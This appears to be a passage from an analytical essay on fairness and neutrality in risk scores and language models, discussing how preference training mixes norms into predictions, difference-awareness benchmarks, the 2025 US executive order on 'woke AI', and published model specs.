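The most defensible arrangement is therefore to divide the choice. After hearing from the people affected, a legislature would decide which groups and errors matter most and protect those people's right to challenge the result. Developers would report the effects of each option, and the court or bank would set its threshold within the law and be accountable for it. This gives people who disagree a reason to accept the procedure, but it does not guarantee a fair outcome.

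## Language models, where prediction and decision are not separate steps

A court can apply its own threshold because it receives a score. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually produces a finished answer instead. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to lend a cousin $5,000 may get advice that reflects both an estimate of the chance that the cousin will repay and a view of how much risk is acceptable. The user sees only the advice, so they can't keep the estimate and apply their own view of risk.

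### How norms get into the answer

A language model starts out as a predictive model. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, comes next. At this stage its probabilities describe how people write, and one can check them against real text.

Developers then train it to give answers that people prefer. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and the developers adjust the language model to earn more reward without straying too far from where it began. In the ideal case, the result is

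new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose a blunt answer had a probability of 80% and a tactful one 20%, and the raters' preference for tact multiplies the odds of the tactful answer by 12. Its probability is now 75%. That number no longer estimates what anybody would write. It mixes a prediction with the raters' norms, much like the risk scores of the designer who tripled the loss for missed reoffenders.

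Developers also use written principles. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic says the constitution is a crucial part of training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but admits that Claude may not always live up to it. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) view both kinds of training as combining an ethics-driven model with the main one. The norms and the model can stay separate during development, since a company can rewrite a principle and train again, but users get only the combined result.

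### Why the usual fairness measures do not carry over

Anthis and colleagues argue that nobody can make a general-purpose language model fair by the standards that researchers developed for loans and bail. Even the simplest standard, withholding sensitive facts, is hard to apply to ordinary text, which has no equivalent of the column a bank can delete to hide an applicant's sex. Suppose a story says that Alice had an easy trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. If the mention of Portugal is removed, readers can no longer guess that she went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Models can also infer a writer's age, location and gender from a Reddit profile.

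Comparing error rates requires a population and an outcome. ProPublica had both, because COMPAS rated defendants in one county and the records showed who was arrested again. A chatbot has users in many countries who ask it to do thousands of different things, so there is no single population or outcome to use. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no nontrivial model can perform fairly on every population someone might apply it to. The relevant groups also change with the task. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, but someone drafting an email about how men and women behave in their office needs the model to consider it, and a doctor may too. Treating similar people similarly is no easier, because nobody has a measure of similarity that suits all these uses.

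Some fairness measures have nothing to measure when a chatbot answers a question directly. Researchers who study search engines, for example, ask whether websites get a fair share of visitors. If a chatbot explains how to roast coffee beans using facts from ten websites and sends readers to none of them, all ten get zero visitors, so there is no traffic to divide fairly or unfairly.

Fairness in each part also does not guarantee fairness in the whole. Suppose an employer uses one model to screen applications and another to score interviews, and hires everyone who passes both. Each model passes 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. The same 50 men pass both, but only 20 women do. The hiring process then violates statistical parity even though each model satisfies it.

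The paper's title claims more than its argument supports. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, that someone may invent measures better suited to these models, and that partial fairness remains possible. Their argument is strongest against certifying a model as fair once for every use. A bank that uses a language model to approve loans in one region knows who applied and what happened to them, so it can count wrongful refusals in each group as it would with any other tool. The argument therefore supports Selbst and colleagues' warning about moving a solution from one setting to another, but not their stronger claim that fairness is never a property of a model.

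### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 tests of language models and found that 32 reward models for never distinguishing between groups. They think this helps explain failures such as Google Gemini's pictures of racially diverse Nazis.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half. Four sets concern facts, including American law. One question is whether a clothing shop with a no-headwear rule may forbid a job applicant to wear a baseball cap or, instead, a hijab. The answer is the cap, because employers must make reasonable allowance for religion. The other four sets concern value judgments, such as which of two stereotyped assumptions does more harm, or whether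 an occupation needs a greater effort to recruit Black Americans.

They used two measures. *Difference awareness* is how often the model picks the right group when a question calls for a distinction. *Contextual awareness* falls when the model also distinguishes between groups it should treat alike. If a model picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and draws an unwarranted distinction on 200 of 1,000 questions that don't, it scores 60% on difference awareness and 600/(600 + 200), or 75%, on contextual awareness.

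The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, had scored at least 95% on popular fairness tests, but they rarely exceeded 75% on either new measure. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, so that weakness was unlikely to disappear as models improved.

The division into facts and values helps with assessment because anyone can mark the factual questions without taking a moral view. The law on hijabs, for example, is the same whether or not one approves of it. The answers to the value questions, however, depend on norms the researchers chose. Someone who opposes affirmative action would answer that no group needs extra help, and would score zero for difference awareness on that set. Wang and colleagues accept this. They invite users to pick the sets whose values they share and advise against averaging across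 all eight. A low score on the value questions may therefore mean that a model can't recognise a relevant difference, or that its training gave it a different norm.

### What instructions can restore

Users and businesses can tell a language model what they want, which seems to return some of the norms to the person making the decision. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes how OpenAI divides control. The company sets boundaries, developers who build products on its models give directions within them, and users give directions within the limits set by both. A bank could tell a model to estimate each applicant's chance of default and leave the decision to a loan officer.

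In the two-part system, a bank that moves its threshold leaves every score unchanged, but an instruction to a language model is more text for the same model to process, and it may change things the bank wanted to keep. Wang and colleagues found this when they added four published prompts meant to reduce bias. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, even on factual questions, so instructions that expressed a norm also changed answers about facts. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged difference awareness raised it, but also led the models to draw more unwarranted distinctions.

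In a follow-up study, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the value questions to ten models, including recent ones. They suspected that models fall back on equal treatment because they have to decide whether group membership matters and answer the question in a single step. So they first asked each model whether group membership mattered in the case, then asked for its answer. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was correct. The last two columns follow from its overall accuracy, since each kind of question makes up half the set.

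| Subject | Distinction correct: asked directly | Distinction correct: two steps | Equal treatment correct: asked directly | Equal treatment correct: two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% | 42% | 97% | 96% |
| Harmful phrases | 27% | 44% | 92% | 94% |
| Affirmative action | 77% | 90% | 44% | 14% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 56% | 96% | 65% |

The two steps helped with harmful assumptions and phrases, with almost no downside. For affirmative action, the model decided in the first step that group membership mattered in 97% of the questions, when it mattered in only half. It then recommended extra help for one group in most of the occupations where the researchers thought neither group needed it.

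Zhang and colleagues also replaced the model's first step with their own verdict, which is the closest test here of whether an outsider can supply the norm. On affirmative action, GPT-5.6 Luna's overall accuracy was 86% when given the right verdict and 27% when given the wrong one, so the model largely followed the verdict. On harmful phrases, accuracy was 69% and 68%, so the verdict made hardly any difference. A bank that supplied its own norm therefore could not assume that the model would apply it.

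The experiment may underrate current models, because they had to answer without reasoning first. The verdicts were also oddly worded as the single words "liberty" and "difference", after John Rawls's two principles of justice. Rawls's principle of liberty is about basic rights, not about ignoring group membership. A plain instruction might have worked better.

Developers can train a model to make the first judgment. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Llama-3-8B, only whether each question required distinguishing between groups. It answered yes 89% of the time, although only half did. After training, it was right on 97% of the value questions but only 65% of the factual ones, so it had learned the researchers' norms more thoroughly than the facts. An early stage of the training also made its explanations worse. For example, it correctly concluded that a Catholic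 diocese may prefer a Catholic as director of religious education, but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. Further training on safer explanations removed most such cases.

### Neutral towards what?

Even if norms are bound to shape a language model's answers, a developer might try to keep the model neutral. In *Algorithmic neutrality*, the philosopher Phillips-Brown (2023) defines a system as neutral only if no values outside its aim play a role in how it delivers its results. A tour guide who is supposed to show visitors the local sights is not neutral if he takes them to shops that pay a commission, and neither is a photocopier that is built not to copy banknotes.

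The main example is a search engine, whose aim is to find relevant pages. Suppose a curious child searches for "hurricanes". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form and describes an obscure one, and another is a short page about Hurricane Katrina. The first is more informative, but the second covers a better-known hurricane, and relevance alone doesn't determine which of these matters more. The search engine has to put one page on top, so some other value must settle the order. Phillips-Brown says that such a value *supplements* the aim, and this is unavoidable. A value *overrides* the aim when it puts a less relevant page above a more relevant one, which is avoidable. European regulators found that Google had done this to promote its own shopping service.

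Even a random choice requires deciding first what to be neutral between. Suppose two Democrats and four Republicans are running for office, and a newspaper can interview only one of them. If it draws from all six, the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it draws a party first and then a candidate from that party, each Democrat has twice the chance of each Republican.

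Phillips-Brown concludes that most systems that affect people's lives cannot be neutral, and that neutrality is in itself neither fair nor unfair. The photocopier's refusal, for example, is not neutral, but few people object to it. The important questions are which outside values play a role and whether they should.

This account covers chatbots that answer search queries, but it is harder to apply to a general assistant because people disagree about what the assistant is for. Refusing to explain how to make a weapon overrides the assistant's aim if that aim is to do whatever the user asks, but serves it if the aim is to be useful to society. Because the definition takes the aim as given, two people can agree on the definition and on everything the assistant does, and still disagree about whether it is neutral.

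### A government that requires neutrality

Phillips-Brown distinguishes complete neutrality from *local* neutrality, which excludes only values of a certain kind, such as political ones. Local neutrality is possible, and the United States government now requires roughly this of the language models it buys. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", took effect in July 2025. According to the summary in ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), agencies must buy models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in the models' output unless users ask for those judgments or can readily see them.

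The administration's main reason is accuracy. It argues that social agendas distort models' output, and it calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the most destructive of these agendas. As an example, it cites a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races (Federal Register, 2025). It also presents the rule as a choice about what the government buys, saying that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. An agency that serves citizens of every party has good reason not to want a partisan chatbot.

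Critics doubt that the rule will be neutral in practice. Senator Edward Markey, who urged AI companies to resist it, warned that it gives them a financial reason to avoid answers that would displease the administration. Phillips-Brown's account suggests that a model could also put a party at a disadvantage when its developer has no political motive. If the developer designs the model to favour well-known subjects, a small party struggling for attention will appear in fewer answers. The party can fairly complain, because the developer could just as well have given fame less weight. The model could still comply with the order, which prohibits only intentional judgments.

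Wang and colleagues and the administration both want models to get historical and legal facts right, even when that means distinguishing between groups. But a developer who trained a model to give Wang and colleagues' preferred answers to their questions on affirmative action would be encoding the kind of judgment that the order prohibits. A model that always answered that no group needs extra help would also take a side. A chatbot can avoid taking a side by explaining both positions, but an agency that uses a model to rank job applicants can't, because the ranking has to follow one policy or another.

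The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that relies heavily on disclosure. It tells agencies to ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions, and to write the requirement into contracts. Disclosure is easier to check than neutrality, and the approach resembles Kraemer and colleagues' advice that designers disclose the value judgments they can't leave to users.

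Developers have also published tests of political even-handedness. Anthropic's test, released in November 2025, compares how fully a model helps with matching requests from opposite political sides. OpenAI's test, released in October 2025, uses questions on the same topics worded with different political slants. Both can detect a model that writes a persuasive essay for one party and a grudging one for the other. But somebody has to choose the topics and the sides, as with the newspaper's interviews, and a test built on two American parties will not detect unfairness to a third. Equal help is also a poor standard when one side has its facts wrong.

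### A company that states its values

OpenAI takes a different approach in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, organises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI did this because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

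In Phillips-Brown's terms, if the aim is to do what the user intends, some of these values override that aim and others supplement it. Harm minimisation overrides it when a model refuses a dangerous request. Care, which Newsroom America describes as including respect for relevant social and professional norms, supplements it when a request leaves something open. For example, a user who asks for a letter to a grieving colleague may not mention tone, so the model has to choose one. OpenAI cannot leave this setting blank the way a programmer can leave a threshold blank in risk software, because the model has to write something even for users who gave no instruction.

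OpenAI has tried to limit how much it decides. It explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not want to rule on moral questions in general, and it leaves many choices to developers and users. Publishing the Model Spec also lets outsiders object to particular rules, which would be hard if they could see the norms only in the model's behaviour. OpenAI gave transparency and public discussion as reasons for publishing an earlier edition, the *Model Spec* (2025).

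Stated values can still be too vague to guide a decision. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version much like the old one and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader can learn from them what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious fault in a document meant to guide judgment, since a model can't work out from the value "care" whether an occupation needs affirmative action. According to Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, developers around the world have begun to publish model specs, but there is little independent guidance for writing them. Publishing a spec also doesn't give a company the authority to choose norms for everyone who uses its products.

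### What remains of separation for risk scores

Johnson's claim that algorithms contain values is easier to defend for chatbots than for bail tools, because developers train chatbots on people's judgments of which answers are better. Chatbots also routinely apply thick concepts, such as when a user asks whether a boss was unfair. Neither fact shows that a model trained only to predict missed loan payments contains a moral norm. Moral norms could therefore be separable from some risk scores even if they are not separable from chatbots.

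A risk score can lose this advantage if it combines different dangers into one number. Phillips-Brown imagines a pretrial tool with a single score for two dangers, that a defendant will commit a crime and that they will fail to appear in court. Suppose the chances are 30% and 10% for one defendant and 25% and 20% for another. If the dangers count equally, the second defendant scores higher, 45 to 40. If a new crime counts three times as much, the first defendant scores higher, 100 to 95. No fact about the defendants determines which weighting is right. The tool could instead report the two probabilities separately and leave the weighting to the court, as the economists would advise.

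The same remedy can be applied to some uses of language models. A bank could ask a model only for a probability of default, check those probabilities against actual repayments in each group, and apply its own threshold. Hedden's standard could then be applied, which isn't possible when the model only gives advice. Before relying on the probabilities, the bank should run the same 1,000 past applications through the model twice, telling it once that defaults are ruinous and once that they cost little. The estimates should be the same both times. If they are higher when the model is told that defaults are ruinous, the model is mixing the cost of a default into its probability, and a bank that then sets a cautious threshold will count that cost twice.
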